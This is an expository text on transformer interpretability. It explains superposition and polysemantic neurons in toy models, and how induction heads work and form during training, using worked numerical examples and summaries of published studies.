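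The shapes resemble solutions to the Thomson problem of how electrons on a sphere would arrange themselves to get as far apart as possible. Many of the shapes also occupy separate sets of dimensions at right angles to one another. A feature at one corner of a triangle therefore interferes only with the features at the other two corners, not with the hundreds elsewhere, which reduces the chance that several small errors will add up.

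Such regular shapes may not survive outside the toy model, because real features differ in importance and frequency, and many occur together. When the researchers made one feature in a pentagon more frequent, the other four moved away from it. When they made it rare enough, the pentagon collapsed into two opposite pairs and the network stopped representing that feature. Shi and colleagues describe later models with other shapes. Features often form one large overlapping group under the quadratic loss of Scherlis and colleagues, and correlated features can form clusters and rings. Elhage and colleagues thought the regular shapes might be partly a quirk of their model. The result that sparse features share dimensions is more robust, since it appears under several losses and has a simple explanation in what those losses penalize.

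### Sharing neurons to compute

The compressed vector h in the basic toy model has no privileged basis, so its coordinates are not strictly neurons. Studying real neurons requires a model whose middle layer applies a nonlinear function and uses it to compute something.

Elhage and colleagues therefore trained a second kind of network to output the absolute value of each feature. One feature needs two ReLU neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). When features were sparse and there were too few neurons to give each feature its own pair, the trained network used the same neurons for several features. This caused some unwanted outputs, such as when one feature excited another feature's output. A second neuron inhibited that output at the same time, and the final ReLU set any negative result to zero.

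Shi and colleagues review later attempts to show the same thing, which have had mixed results. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features. The network did better than one that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. They took this as evidence that it was computing more functions than it had neurons. In 2026, Bhagat and colleagues showed that the task had accidentally included a linear mixture of the features. When they removed the mixture, the advantage disappeared.

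Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then repeated the experiment without the mixture. Their network handled half the features and dropped the others when trained on squared error. Features shared neurons only when the training error was raised to a higher power. With the fourth power, each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. To check that the network relied on this code, they moved one feature's pattern of activity onto the neurons belonging to another feature. The strongest output moved to the second feature in every pair they tested.

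The reason is probably that higher powers give large errors more weight. Under squared error, one error of 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of 0.5. Under the fourth power, it adds as much as sixteen. A network that drops half its features makes large errors on those features and none on the rest, so the higher power favours spreading small errors over all of them. Sparsity and a shortage of neurons were therefore not enough to produce polysemantic neurons in this task, because the loss also mattered. Language models train on a different loss, the logarithm of a probability, so the experiment does not show what happens in their MLP layers.

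Computing with features in shared neurons also requires a wider layer than storing them in shared dimensions. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with its number of dimensions, so a layer can store very many features if only a few are active at a time. Adler and Shavit (2024), whose proofs Shi and colleagues summarise, considered networks of fixed depth and limited precision that must be able to compute any chosen list of logical ANDs between pairs of features. The longest list these networks can handle grows slightly more slowly than the square of the layer's width. A particular list may need far fewer neurons, but the number of features a layer can store still does not show how many it can compute with.

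### How many features can be active at once

Elhage and colleagues relied mostly on experiments and on exact calculations for very small cases. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove results about the same formula, ReLU(Wᵀh + b), for layers of any size. They simplify the task by making each feature either on or off, and by requiring only that the output be positive for the features that are on and zero for the others. By this standard, the triangle succeeds with two active features, because it returns (0.5, 0.5, 0), and fails only when all three are active.

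They found that a layer can handle many more active features on typical inputs than on the worst possible ones. If features switch on at random and their directions are well spread out, a layer with m dimensions and n features can correctly identify nearly every combination of up to about m/log n active features. To guarantee that it identifies every combination, the number of active features has to stay near √m. For a layer with 10,000 dimensions and a million features, these limits are roughly 700 and 100 active features if constant factors are ignored.

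One of their examples has 50 features in 25 dimensions, with every pair of directions equally close to perpendicular. Their theorem guarantees correct results for any combination of up to three active features, but not for more. They also show a combination of six that the same layer recovers correctly. Errors occur when the interference from different features has the same sign and adds up, which seldom happens with random inputs.

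These theorems make the superposition hypothesis more plausible for wide layers, since many features can be active at once as long as their number is well below the number of dimensions. But the theorems take the set of directions as given and do not prove that training would find one. Ivanitskiy and colleagues point out that the directions and biases in their proofs resemble those in trained toy models, which is some evidence that training does find such directions. The theorems also assume that features switch on independently. Real features often occur in groups, and a group whose members interfere with one another would cause errors more often than the random model predicts.

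### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

A layer can have polysemantic neurons even when it has enough dimensions for all its features. In the simplest case, a layer with two neurons represents two perpendicular features that don't line up with them, so each neuron responds to both. As Shi and colleagues explain, a rotation changes what the neurons respond to but leaves the angles between features the same. Polysemanticity therefore depends on the choice of axes, unlike superposition.

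Conversely, superposition can occur without polysemantic neurons where there is no privileged basis and the coordinates don't count as neurons, as in the residual stream or a table of word embeddings. Rotating all three directions in the triangle by 90 degrees gives W₁ a first coordinate of zero, so that coordinate no longer responds to the first feature, but the model works as well as before. No rotation would make the coordinates monosemantic, though. An axis can be perpendicular to at most one of the three directions, so each coordinate always responds to at least two features. In a layer with a privileged basis, having more features than neurons would therefore guarantee some polysemantic neurons.

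Some computations also mix their inputs for a good reason. A network that has to multiply two numbers can use the identity

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²) / 4

and devote some neurons to each square. A neuron that helps to compute (x + y)² responds to both x and y. Someone who varied the two inputs separately might call it polysemantic, although the problem has only two dimensions and the neuron has one clear job. This would hardly explain a neuron that responds to cats and cars, but it could account for milder mixtures.

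Lecomte and colleagues described another cause, incidental polysemanticity, in 2024. They studied networks with enough neurons for every feature to have its own, but some neurons still became polysemantic. According to Shi and colleagues, random initial weights can favour the same neuron for several features, and noise or a penalty that encourages sparse activity can then keep those features on that neuron. Lecomte and colleagues demonstrated this mechanism in simplified settings and observed it in trained models.

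A common penalty of this kind is the sum of the absolute values of the activations. A feature whose direction has length 1 adds 2 to this sum if it is spread over four neurons at 0.5 each, but only 1 if it is placed on a single neuron. The penalty therefore pushes the feature towards one neuron, most likely the one that started with the largest weight. If two features end up on the same neuron with opposite signs, a ReLU readout can recover either of them when the other is absent. When the features seldom occur together, training puts little pressure on them to separate.

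Such collisions would happen even in a layer with many spare neurons. In a simplified model where 100 features each settle on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five pairs would share a neuron, and about half of those pairs would have opposite signs. Incidental polysemanticity differs from crowding because an equally good network with monosemantic neurons exists, but training did not reach it from that starting point. In a crowded layer, no such network exists unless some features are dropped.

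Whether incidental sharing counts as superposition depends on the definition. Superposition usually means that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions, which is not the case here. But two features that share a neuron have overlapping directions, and Shi and colleagues define superposition by overlap and recovery. Under their definition, a small group of features can be in superposition even in a layer with more dimensions than features. They treat having more recoverable features than dimensions as the stronger claim.

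### From toy models to trained networks

The toy models show that ordinary training can produce superposition. For this to happen, there must be more useful features than dimensions, the features must seldom be active together, and something nonlinear must remove the interference. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear which of their findings carry over to real networks. They built their data from separate features, each with its own direction in the layer. But later studies cited by Shi and colleagues have found that language models represent some quantities along curves and some concepts in several dimensions.

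Barez and colleagues consider superposition in large language models an unproven hypothesis. They note that dictionary learning, the main method for separating superposed features, can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Shi and colleagues report that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from crowding, from rotated features or from incidental causes. To measure this, researchers would need to know the model's features and their directions, which the toy models supply in advance.

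Trained models provide some indirect evidence for the theory of interference. If many directions are spread evenly through m dimensions, the average squared overlap between two of them is 1/m, so doubling a layer's width halves the interference. Liu and colleagues (2025) argued that a language model's loss should also fall in proportion to 1/m as the model gets wider. In openly available models, they found that it fell roughly as 1/m^0.91, close to the prediction. They treated each token in the vocabulary as a feature and examined the final matrix that turns the residual stream into scores. Features are almost certainly crowded there, since a model usually has many more tokens in its vocabulary than dimensions in its residual stream. The result doesn't show whether MLP neurons are polysemantic for the same reason.

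Kong and colleagues (2026) split each neuron into several with fewer connections, keeping the total number of nonzero weights the same. On logical tasks, this made neurons less polysemantic by their measures and improved accuracy, most of all where many features had been sharing a neuron. It also improved several image classifiers. We would expect these results if features had been competing for neurons, though the accuracy gains could have other causes.

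Elhage and colleagues predicted that if a shortage of neurons drives superposition, models with mixture-of-experts layers should have less of it. An ordinary MLP layer computes every neuron for every input, so each extra neuron adds computation. A mixture-of-experts layer uses only some of its neurons at a time. In principle, it could replace one polysemantic neuron with several dedicated ones and need little extra computation, because few of them would be needed for any one input. The prediction could be tested in larger models, but Shi and colleagues looked for a direct test and did not find one.

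## How an induction head works, read from the weights

Researchers have had more success explaining attention heads than MLP neurons. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage and colleagues left out MLP layers, partly because they had made little progress in understanding them. They trained small attention-only transformers, typically with 12 heads per layer, and worked out, mainly by multiplying weight matrices together, how the models made their predictions. The two-layer models, unlike the one-layer models, contained induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

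### What heads can do in one layer

In the one-layer models, the stream that the heads read contains only token embeddings. Researchers can therefore rewrite a head's QK circuit (where it attends) and its OV circuit (what it copies) in terms of tokens. If W_E is the embedding matrix and W_U is the final matrix that produces scores for the next token, the rewritten circuits are

QK: W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W_E

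OV: W_U W_O W_V W_E

Each product is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. An entry in the QK table gives the attention score for one token attending to another. An entry in the OV table gives how much attending to an earlier token changes the score of a possible next token. The largest entries in the two tables combine into triples of tokens, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. In one, an earlier "Israel" and a current "K" raise the score of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset".

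Some mistakes also occur because the two tables are separate. A head that raises the probability of "mind" after "keep … in" and of "bay" after "keep … at" must also raise the probability of "bay" after "keep … in".

In one model, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied, raising the score of whatever token they attended to. Such a head attends to earlier tokens that could plausibly come next, based on statistics from training and not on how the current text had used those tokens.

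### Three ways to combine heads

Heads in the second layer read a stream that already includes the first layer's output. *Induction* (Demidov and Goswami, 2024) distinguishes three ways a later head can use an earlier head's output, according to which matrix reads it. In query composition, W_Q reads the output, which changes what the later head searches for from the current position. In key composition, W_K reads it, which changes what the search can find at each earlier position. In value composition, W_V reads it, which changes what the later head copies.

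Query and key composition both affect where the later head attends. Value composition only chains two movements of information. For example, two heads that each copy from the previous position can together move information two positions forward. To test whether such chains mattered in a two-layer model, Elhage and colleagues held every head's attention pattern fixed, removed the contribution of all the chains at once, and found only a small effect on the loss.

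*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* measured composition between two heads by multiplying the matrix that writes the earlier head's output by the matrix the later head uses to read it, then comparing the size of the product with the sizes of the two matrices. In the two-layer model, the only composition seemed to be key composition between one first-layer head, which attended mainly to the previous token, and several second-layer heads, which were induction heads.

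The researchers later found a bug in the code behind this measurement. The corrected version confirmed the role of the previous-token head but showed that two of the induction heads also read from a second earlier head, which attends to the last several tokens.

### The mechanism, step by step

After the single token "N", GPT-2 predicts common continuations such as "athan" and "ancy". After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it gives "athan" a much higher probability. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) uses this example to set out the simplest explanation, which needs two heads. At the position of "athan", a previous-token head attends one position back and adds a vector to the residual stream that records "N" as the preceding token. At the final "N", the query of an induction head in a later layer matches that record, so the head attends to "athan". Its OV circuit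 then raises the score of "athan" as the next token.

The same steps are easy to follow with numbers. Suppose that the vocabulary has three tokens, a, b and c, and that each is a one-hot vector, with a 1 in its own coordinate and zeros elsewhere. Let tⱼ be the token at position j. Once the previous-token head has recorded tⱼ₋₁ at position j, the induction head's score for attending from position i to position j is

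score(i, j) = tᵢᵀ M tⱼ₋₁, where M = W_Eᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K W′_O W′_V W_E

The primed matrices belong to the previous-token head and the others to the induction head. M is therefore a table that compares the current token with the token before each position. Suppose that M is 5 times the identity matrix, so that the score is 5 if the two tokens are the same and 0 if they differ. For the sequence b, a, c, a, the induction head at the last position computes these values:

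| Position | Token | Recorded predecessor | Score for the final a | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | b | 0 | 0.7% |
| 2 | a | b | 0 | 0.7% |
| 3 | c | a | **5** | **98.0%** |
| 4 | a | c | 0 | 0.7% |

The first position has no predecessor, so the previous-token head can only attend to that position's own token and record b. The softmax function turns the scores into shares by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Position 3 gets a share of e⁵ / (e⁵ + 3), or 148.4 / 151.4. The induction head then copies the tokens in proportion to their shares, which gives 0.98 of c, 0.013 of a and 0.007 of b. This raises the score of c by far the most, and the model predicts c.

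Without the previous-token head, a matching head could only compare the final a with the token at each position. It would give nearly all its attention to the two positions that contain a, and copy a. The attention pattern of an induction head can be misleading because it shows the final a attending to c, but not that the match depends on the token before c.

This procedure does not depend on which tokens a and c are. A one-layer copying head needs to have learned that c can plausibly follow a, while an induction head only needs the pair to have occurred earlier in the text. Elhage and colleagues confirmed this by running their model on a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. The induction heads attended to the right positions even though the text was unlike anything in training.

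In a longer text, the matching position needs a higher score to get the same share of attention. With one matching position among 1,000, a score of 5 would give that position only 13 per cent of the attention, and restoring the 98 per cent would take a score of about 10.8. Attention shares always sum to one, so real induction heads must also attend somewhere when there is no match. In the two-layer model, they attended to a special token at the start of the text and copied almost nothing from it.

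The simple rule also gives no way to choose between matches when the current token has occurred more than once before. If the sequence continues to b, a, c, a, b, a, the final a gives about 49 per cent of its attention to each of the c at position 3 and the b at position 5, since both follow an earlier a. Saanum (2025), in *Not induction heads created equal*, found that some induction heads in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters, attend more to the most recent match, while others attend more to the first. Some also use the tokens before the repeated one, which can show which match fits better.

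### Why one layer is not enough

A one-layer model has no record of which token came before each position, so a position's score cannot depend on that token. For example, an induction head should predict c after the sequence a, c, b, d, a, because c followed the earlier a. After b, c, a, d, a, it should predict d for the same reason. Both sequences contain the same tokens and end in a, so a one-layer model without position information would add up the same contributions and make the same prediction for both.

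Position information lets a head tell these two sequences apart. However, the model must still carry everything it needs to know about which token stood next to which in the heads' weighted sums at the last position, and those sums have a limited size. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned this limit into a theorem. In their version of the task, the model must output, at every position, the token that followed the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token, or a blank if there was none. If a one-layer transformer does this correctly for every sequence of length n over an alphabet of three symbols, then

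h × m × p ≥ cn

where h is the number of heads, m is the dimension of the embeddings, p is the number of bits of precision and c is a positive constant.

In the proof, Alice has a list of k bits, and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice does not know which. She may send Bob one message. The message needs at least k bits, because otherwise two different lists would produce the same message, and Bob would get a wrong answer at some place where the lists differ.

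A one-layer transformer that solved the task would give Alice and Bob a way to do this. They write a sequence in which Alice's bits fill every second place. Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a 0 before each of the others, and the sequence ends with another question mark. If Alice's bits are 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second, the sequence is

0, 1, ?, 0, 0, 1, ?

The correct output at the end is the token that followed the earlier question mark, which is Bob's bit. A head's output at the last position is a weighted average over all the tokens, so Alice can calculate the part that comes from her tokens and Bob can calculate the rest. For each head, Alice sends m numbers for the average over her tokens and one for their total weight. With h heads and p bits per number, her message is h × m × p bits long, up to a constant factor. It must have at least k bits, and k is (n − 1)/2,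 so the size of the transformer has to grow at least in proportion to n.

The theorem holds for any encoding of tokens and positions and for any function that turns the final vector into an answer, so adding an MLP layer after the attention would not avoid the limit. A two-layer transformer can solve the task with a fixed number of heads and dimensions if its precision grows with the logarithm of n and the vocabulary has at most n tokens. If the text grows from 1,000 tokens to a million, the minimum size for one layer grows a thousandfold, while the size that is enough for two layers roughly doubles. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) shows that two layers are also enough for heads that match the last k tokens instead of only the last one, for any k.

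The theorem sets a minimum size for one-layer models that can do the task. A one-layer model with 12 heads, 768 dimensions and 16 bits of precision, close to those that Elhage and colleagues trained, has a product h × m × p of about 147,000. Their models could take in 2,048 tokens, and for sequences of that length the minimum product required by the proof is at most roughly 1,000. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a one-layer solution at that size, so it can't explain why such models lack induction heads. Training may be unlikely to find a one-layer solution. Sanford and colleagues report that *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) found it difficult to train one-layer models on a version of the task, although two-layer models learned it.

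### A second mechanism in GPT-2

Olsson and colleagues report evidence that GPT-2 also implements induction in another way, using positions. GPT-2 adds a learned position vector to each token's embedding (*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, 2026), so later layers can read and copy positions as well as tokens.

In the sequence b, a, c, a, this mechanism starts with a head that attends from the final a to the earlier a and copies the earlier a's position, 2, into the residual stream at the final a. The induction head uses this position to form its query, shifts it forward by one, and attends to position 3, which holds c. This is called query composition because the first head's output changes the query at the last position. A previous-token head instead changes the keys at the other positions.

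A fixed matrix can shift a position by one if the position code has a suitable form. Suppose the code places each position on a circle, 30 degrees past the previous one. Position 2 is then at 60 degrees and position 3 at 90, and a matrix that rotates by 30 degrees moves any position to the next. Real position codes use many such circles with different step sizes, so positions do not repeat after one turn.

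The two-layer models of Elhage and colleagues could not use this mechanism because they added positions only to the queries and keys, not to the stream. Models with rotary position encoding, a popular method that rotates queries and keys according to their positions, cannot use it for the same reason. GPT-2 also has the ordinary mechanism, and *Talking Heads* (2024) examines a previous-token head in one layer paired with an induction head in the next.

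### Testing for induction heads

Researchers identify induction heads by testing their weights or their behaviour. The weight test checks the two matrices that the mechanism requires. The matching matrix M should give a position a high score when the token before it is the same as the current token, and the head's OV circuit should raise the score of the token the head attends to. Both matrices should therefore map tokens to themselves, at least roughly.

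Elhage and colleagues test for copying with eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only multiplies by a number, called its eigenvalue. If an OV circuit has a positive eigenvalue, some combination of tokens, such as a group of plural words, raises its own score. A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative, while a matrix that copies should have mostly positive ones. In the two-layer model, the eigenvalues of both matrices were overwhelmingly positive for every induction head.

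Positive eigenvalues are good evidence of copying but not proof. Suppose that there are two tokens and the OV circuit is

| | Attending to token 1 | Attending to token 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Effect on the score of token 1** | −1 | 3 |
| **Effect on the score of token 2** | −2 | 4 |

The eigenvalues of this matrix are 1 and 2, both positive, but attending to the first token lowers that token's score. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, here −1 + 4, so positive eigenvalues show only that attending to a token raises its score on average.

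The test may also be circular, because the researchers chose which heads to examine by their key composition and then tested a matrix that is part of that composition. They reply that strong composition doesn't imply positive eigenvalues. The bug in their measurement somewhat strengthens the objection, since the faulty version happened to respond especially strongly to induction heads. But their reply still holds, because the measurement would be the same if every entry in M had the opposite sign.

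The behavioural test is easier to apply to large models. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a study of how GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence, used 100 random tokens repeated once to make a sequence of 200. The token at position 130 is the same as the token at position 30, so an induction head at position 130 should attend to position 31. A head's prefix-matching score is the share of attention it gives to the expected position, averaged over the second copy. A head that spread its attention evenly would score 1 per cent or less. The copying score measures how much the head raises the model's output score for the token it attends to.

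In ordinary text, a one-layer copying head might attend to the right token because that token often follows the current one. Olsson and colleagues chose random sequences to rule out this explanation, since such statistics don't help there. They defined an induction head as any head that shows both prefix matching and copying on a repeated random sequence, because testing the weights is much harder in models with MLP layers. The scores form a continuum, but they found a clear group of heads that scored well above chance.

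### When the tests disagree

In the small attention-only models, the two tests agree. Olsson and colleagues state that every induction head in them has both the matching term and a copying circuit with positive eigenvalues. In other models, there is reason to expect the tests to differ. A head in GPT-2 that shifts positions would pass the behavioural test but could fail a test for key composition with a previous-token head. In models with more than 16 layers, a few heads attend to the right token but lower its score, so they show prefix matching without copying.

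A head may also follow the induction rule on random tokens and do something else on ordinary text. The post *some common confusion about induction heads* suggests that such a head may use induction as a fallback. Repeated random tokens contain no grammar or meaning, so a head that normally uses both would have little left to use except the repetition. In GPT-2 small, for example, four heads in the circuit for indirect objects are in the top 10 per cent on both scores, although they do different jobs at different stages of the circuit. The study of that circuit classes two of them as induction heads and the other two as "name movers", which copy the correct name into the prediction and depend indirectly on the output of the induction heads.

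The test can also miss relevant heads. The post mentions an experiment that replaced the distant part of the text for one head at a time and measured how much worse the model's predictions became. Some heads in GPT-2 small depended heavily on distant text but had low induction scores, and nobody had yet worked out what they were doing.

### From small models to large ones

Researchers can give a nearly complete account of a model from its weights if the model is small and its task is simple. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model with one head per layer, no MLP layers and 32 tokens. Each input listed items with their labels, then repeated one item, and the model had to give that item's label. The researchers rewrote the weights in terms of tokens and positions. In the first layer, the large entries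 connected each position to the one before it. In the second layer, they connected the current token to the token that the first head had retrieved. In the output matrix, they connected each token that the second head retrieved to a prediction of that same token. The other entries were close to zero, apart from some noise.

This model had nothing to learn except induction, whereas the two-layer model of Elhage and colleagues was trained on ordinary text. The two-head explanation is less complete for that model. Researchers at Redwood Research tested it with causal scrubbing, a method that replaces the activations an explanation treats as irrelevant and measures how much of the model's performance survives. According to the post on common confusions, the two-head mechanism is probably the best short description of what these induction heads do. But the heads also use many other paths through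 the network, whose contributions are unclear. Some seem to help the heads match more than one preceding token.

MLP layers are a bigger obstacle. In an attention-only model, researchers can multiply the output matrix of one head by the input matrix of another to get a fixed measure of the connection between them. An MLP layer between the two heads adds routes that no single matrix can describe, because how much of the first head's signal gets through depends on the rest of the text. Suppose a previous-token head adds 2 to the input of a ReLU neuron. If everything else in the stream adds −3, the neuron outputs 0. If everything else adds 1, it outputs 3.

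Researchers can still calculate the direct connection through the residual stream in such models. Elhage and colleagues report that large models form many induction heads and that key composition with a previous-token head remains the basic building block of these heads. To account for the other routes, however, researchers would have to know what the neurons along them respond to, and polysemantic neurons make that difficult. Elhage and colleagues had found few interpretable neurons in the MLP layers of language models. The main exceptions were about 5 per cent of the way through the model and often responded to groups of short phrases with similar meanings.

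MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Many attention heads also interact with these layers, so researchers can explain less than the remaining third through attention alone. In 2022 Olsson and colleagues wrote that they could not yet reverse engineer induction heads in models with MLP layers. They relied mainly on indirect evidence from training for their claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning in large models.

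## When induction heads form during training

To study training, Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers, each trained once, with copies, or snapshots, saved along the way. Many were small models with one to six layers. Six larger models had 4 to 40 layers and 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

### An abrupt change early in training

In models with more than one layer, the token-loss difference (the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th) was below 0.15 nats early in training. It rose to about 0.4 nats between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and stayed there until training ended. Loss in nats uses the natural logarithm, so a difference of 0.15 nats means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability e^0.15, or about 1.16, times as high at the 500th position as at the 50th. At 0.4 nats, the probability is about 1.5 times as high.

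Heads with high prefix-matching scores appeared in the same window. The loss curve, which steadily flattened everywhere else, also had a bump there, where the loss fell more steeply than just before. The loss is an average over many thousands of tokens, so a visible bump means that many predictions changed. Learning arithmetic would barely change the curve. One-layer models had no bump, formed no induction heads and never developed much of a token-loss difference.

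Olsson and colleagues call this a phase change, here meaning a sudden change during training. Their figures for its timing are not entirely consistent, since they also give a range of about 1 to 3 billion tokens for the small models.

The predictions that changed are the ones that induction heads should affect. In the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before "Mrs Potter" appears. During the phase change, one model got much better at completing the repeated name "The Dursleys" and worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs". A head that copies what followed the earlier "Mrs" would explain the second result, while a general improvement in English hardly would. Olsson and colleagues describe the passage as an anecdote, though they found that most of the differences in the model's predictions there involved repeated tokens.

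Oddly, the token-loss difference ended at about 0.4 nats in all the models, from two layers to 13 billion parameters. Large models predict better than small ones at every position, but they gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens, so subtracting one later loss from another cancels it. For example, a small model with losses of 4.0 and 3.6 at the two positions has the same difference as a large one with losses of 3.0 and 2.6. So a model may still be changing how it uses context even when the difference stays constant during training. Its loss at the 50th token keeps falling, and reducing a lower loss by another 0.4 nats is probably harder and may take additional mechanisms.

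### Other explanations for the coincidence

The two changes coincided in so many models that chance is unlikely to explain it. But Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that all the models trained on a given dataset saw the same text in the same order, so something in that text might have triggered both changes. To check this, they trained another set of small models on books alone and saw the same pattern. The one-layer models also saw the same text as the others but showed neither change.

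The training schedule is another possible cause. Olsson and colleagues write that the window does not seem to match any scheduled change. But in the small models, the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, rose gradually over the first 1.5 billion tokens, so this warm-up ended inside their window of 1 to 3 billion tokens. The warm-up can't have caused the phase change alone, because the one-layer models had the same schedule and showed no phase change, but it may have affected the timing.

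The coincidence is also harder to establish in the larger models. The small models had 200 snapshots, one for roughly every 50 million tokens. The larger models had at most 15, with the number of training steps doubling from one to the next. Near the phase change, most of the larger models had snapshots at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so two changes almost 2 billion tokens apart could have looked simultaneous.

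The most serious alternative explanation is that the formation of induction heads and the improvement in in-context learning have a common cause. The model may begin at this point to use the output of one layer's heads in another layer, which would allow induction heads to form along with many other combinations of heads. Large models have more heads and so more possible combinations. Above some size, the other combinations might together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do. Observing more models would not settle the question, because both explanations predict that the two changes happen at the same time.

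### Smeared keys

Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture to make induction heads easier to form. Normally, an induction head relies on a previous-token head to put information about the preceding token into each position's key, the vector that a query is compared with. In the modified models, each head does this itself by mixing each key with the one before it:

k′ⱼ = λkⱼ + (1 − λ)kⱼ₋₁

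Here kⱼ is the ordinary key at position j, and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that each head learns during training. Olsson and colleagues call the result a smeared key. The first token keeps its ordinary key because no token comes before it.

If λ is close to 0, each position has the key of the preceding token. In the sequence b, a, c, a, the position of c then has the key of a. A head that attends to keys matching the current token will attend from the final a to c. Since only the keys are smeared, the head copies c, so a single layer is enough for induction.

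If induction heads cause most of the rise in the token-loss difference, one-layer models with smeared keys should show the rise too, and deeper models might show it earlier than usual. If induction heads are only one of several major causes, part of the rise might come earlier and the rest at the usual time. With smeared keys, the one-layer model went through the phase change, and the two-layer model went through it earlier than a control model with ordinary keys.

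The smeared-key experiment is better evidence than the coincidence alone. A one-layer model has no layers to combine, so its rise in in-context learning cannot come from a new ability to combine them. But smeared keys could help with any pattern that depends on two neighbouring tokens, not only induction. Olsson and colleagues conclude that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large increase in in-context learning. They consider the experiment weak evidence about large models, where other mechanisms may also contribute or take over later in training.

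Timing alone cannot show how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning. More than 75 per cent of the final token-loss difference forms during the phase change, but Olsson and colleagues call it naive to credit induction heads with all of it. They also consider their case stronger for the moment of the phase change than for the end of training. Because they timed the change with the token-loss difference, the timing is weak evidence about few-shot accuracy, which Yin and Steinhardt attribute mainly to another kind of head. Barez and colleagues still cite the coincidence in timing as support for the induction mechanism, but alongside ablation and circuit analysis.

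### Why the change is sudden

Language models learn many things at once, so later researchers studied smaller models on tasks that require something like induction. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained two-layer models without MLP layers on short sequences of images and labels. Each sequence contained two images from different classes, each followed by a label, and then a final image from one of those classes, which the model had to label. The labels were random in every sequence, so memorising them did not help.

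The models first reached a long plateau at 50 per cent accuracy. They had learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence, out of five possible labels, but not to match the images. Accuracy then rose quickly to 99.99 per cent as induction heads formed.

One explanation for such a plateau is that an induction head has several parts that are of little use without one another. Singh and colleagues illustrate this with a toy loss that depends on a product of three learned vectors. A version with single numbers is

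L = ½(1 − abc)²

Training moves a towards its final value at the rate bc(1 − abc). If a, b and c all start at 0.1, this rate is about 0.01. It is about 0.1 if c is already at its final value of 1, and 0.9 if b and c both are. Progress is therefore slow when all three must be learned, until they have grown a little and each speeds up the others. If only a is left to learn, there is no plateau, and progress slows smoothly as a approaches 1.

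Singh and colleagues tested this explanation with a method they call clamping. They fixed parts of the induction circuit in their finished state from the start of training and watched the model learn the rest.

| Clamped from the start | How the rest is learned |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Plateau, then a change lasting about 200,000 training steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Much the same |
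| The whole first-layer computation | Sharper change, lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a change lasting about 50,000 steps |
| First layer and copying | Close to a smooth curve |
| Everything needed for matching | Smooth curve |

Singh and colleagues used these results to identify three interacting parts: the previous-token computation in the first layer, the matching in the second, and the copying of the label to the output. Earlier researchers had mostly focused on the first two and assumed that copying was easy to learn. Matching took longer to learn when Singh and colleagues increased the number of image classes, and copying took longer when they increased the number of labels. Both changes delayed the formation of induction heads, so a researcher could not tell from the delay alone which part had caused it.

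Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might similarly delay induction heads in language models by making copying harder. They did not test this, and their models were very small. But clamping gives causal evidence that snapshots can't, because researchers can see how one part is learned when the others are already in place.

The experiments also help explain why models form so many induction heads. All eight heads in the second layer behaved like induction heads to some degree. The strongest could solve the task alone with about 98 per cent accuracy, and the other seven together did about as well without it. When Singh and colleagues trained models with only one working head in the second layer, each of the eight could learn the task, but more slowly than the full set did. The additional heads seem to speed up training, even though the finished model can solve the task without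 them.

### A simpler solution comes first

In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) used a task closer to predicting text. Each sequence came from a Markov chain, usually with two or three symbols, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. The researchers drew new probabilities at random for every sequence, so the model had to estimate them from the sequence itself.

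The best estimate comes from counting what followed the current symbol earlier on. If the current symbol has occurred N times before and symbol j followed it c times, the best estimate of the probability that j comes next is

(c + 1) / (N + k)

where k is the number of symbols. Suppose that there are three symbols and a has occurred four times, with b following three times and c once. The best estimates are then 1/7 for a, 4/7 for b and 2/7 for c.

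An induction head can approximate this by attending equally to every position that follows an earlier a, which gives 3/4 for b and 1/4 for c. The two predictions converge as the sequence gets longer. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head, and their two-layer models learned to behave this way.

The models passed through three stages. First they gave every symbol the same probability. Then they predicted each symbol according to how often it had occurred in the sequence, ignoring the order. After a long plateau, the loss dropped quickly and they began to use the current symbol to predict the next one. A one-layer model never reached the third stage. On chains where each symbol depends on the previous two, three-headed models went through four stages, again from simpler statistics to more complex ones.

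The plateau in the experiment with images and labels was similar, as those models had learned which labels were present but not which one belonged to which image. To test whether the simpler solution helped or hindered learning induction, Edelman and colleagues changed the training data so that counting symbols gave no useful information. These models learned much faster and mostly skipped the plateau, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. This suggests that the simpler solution delays the better one.

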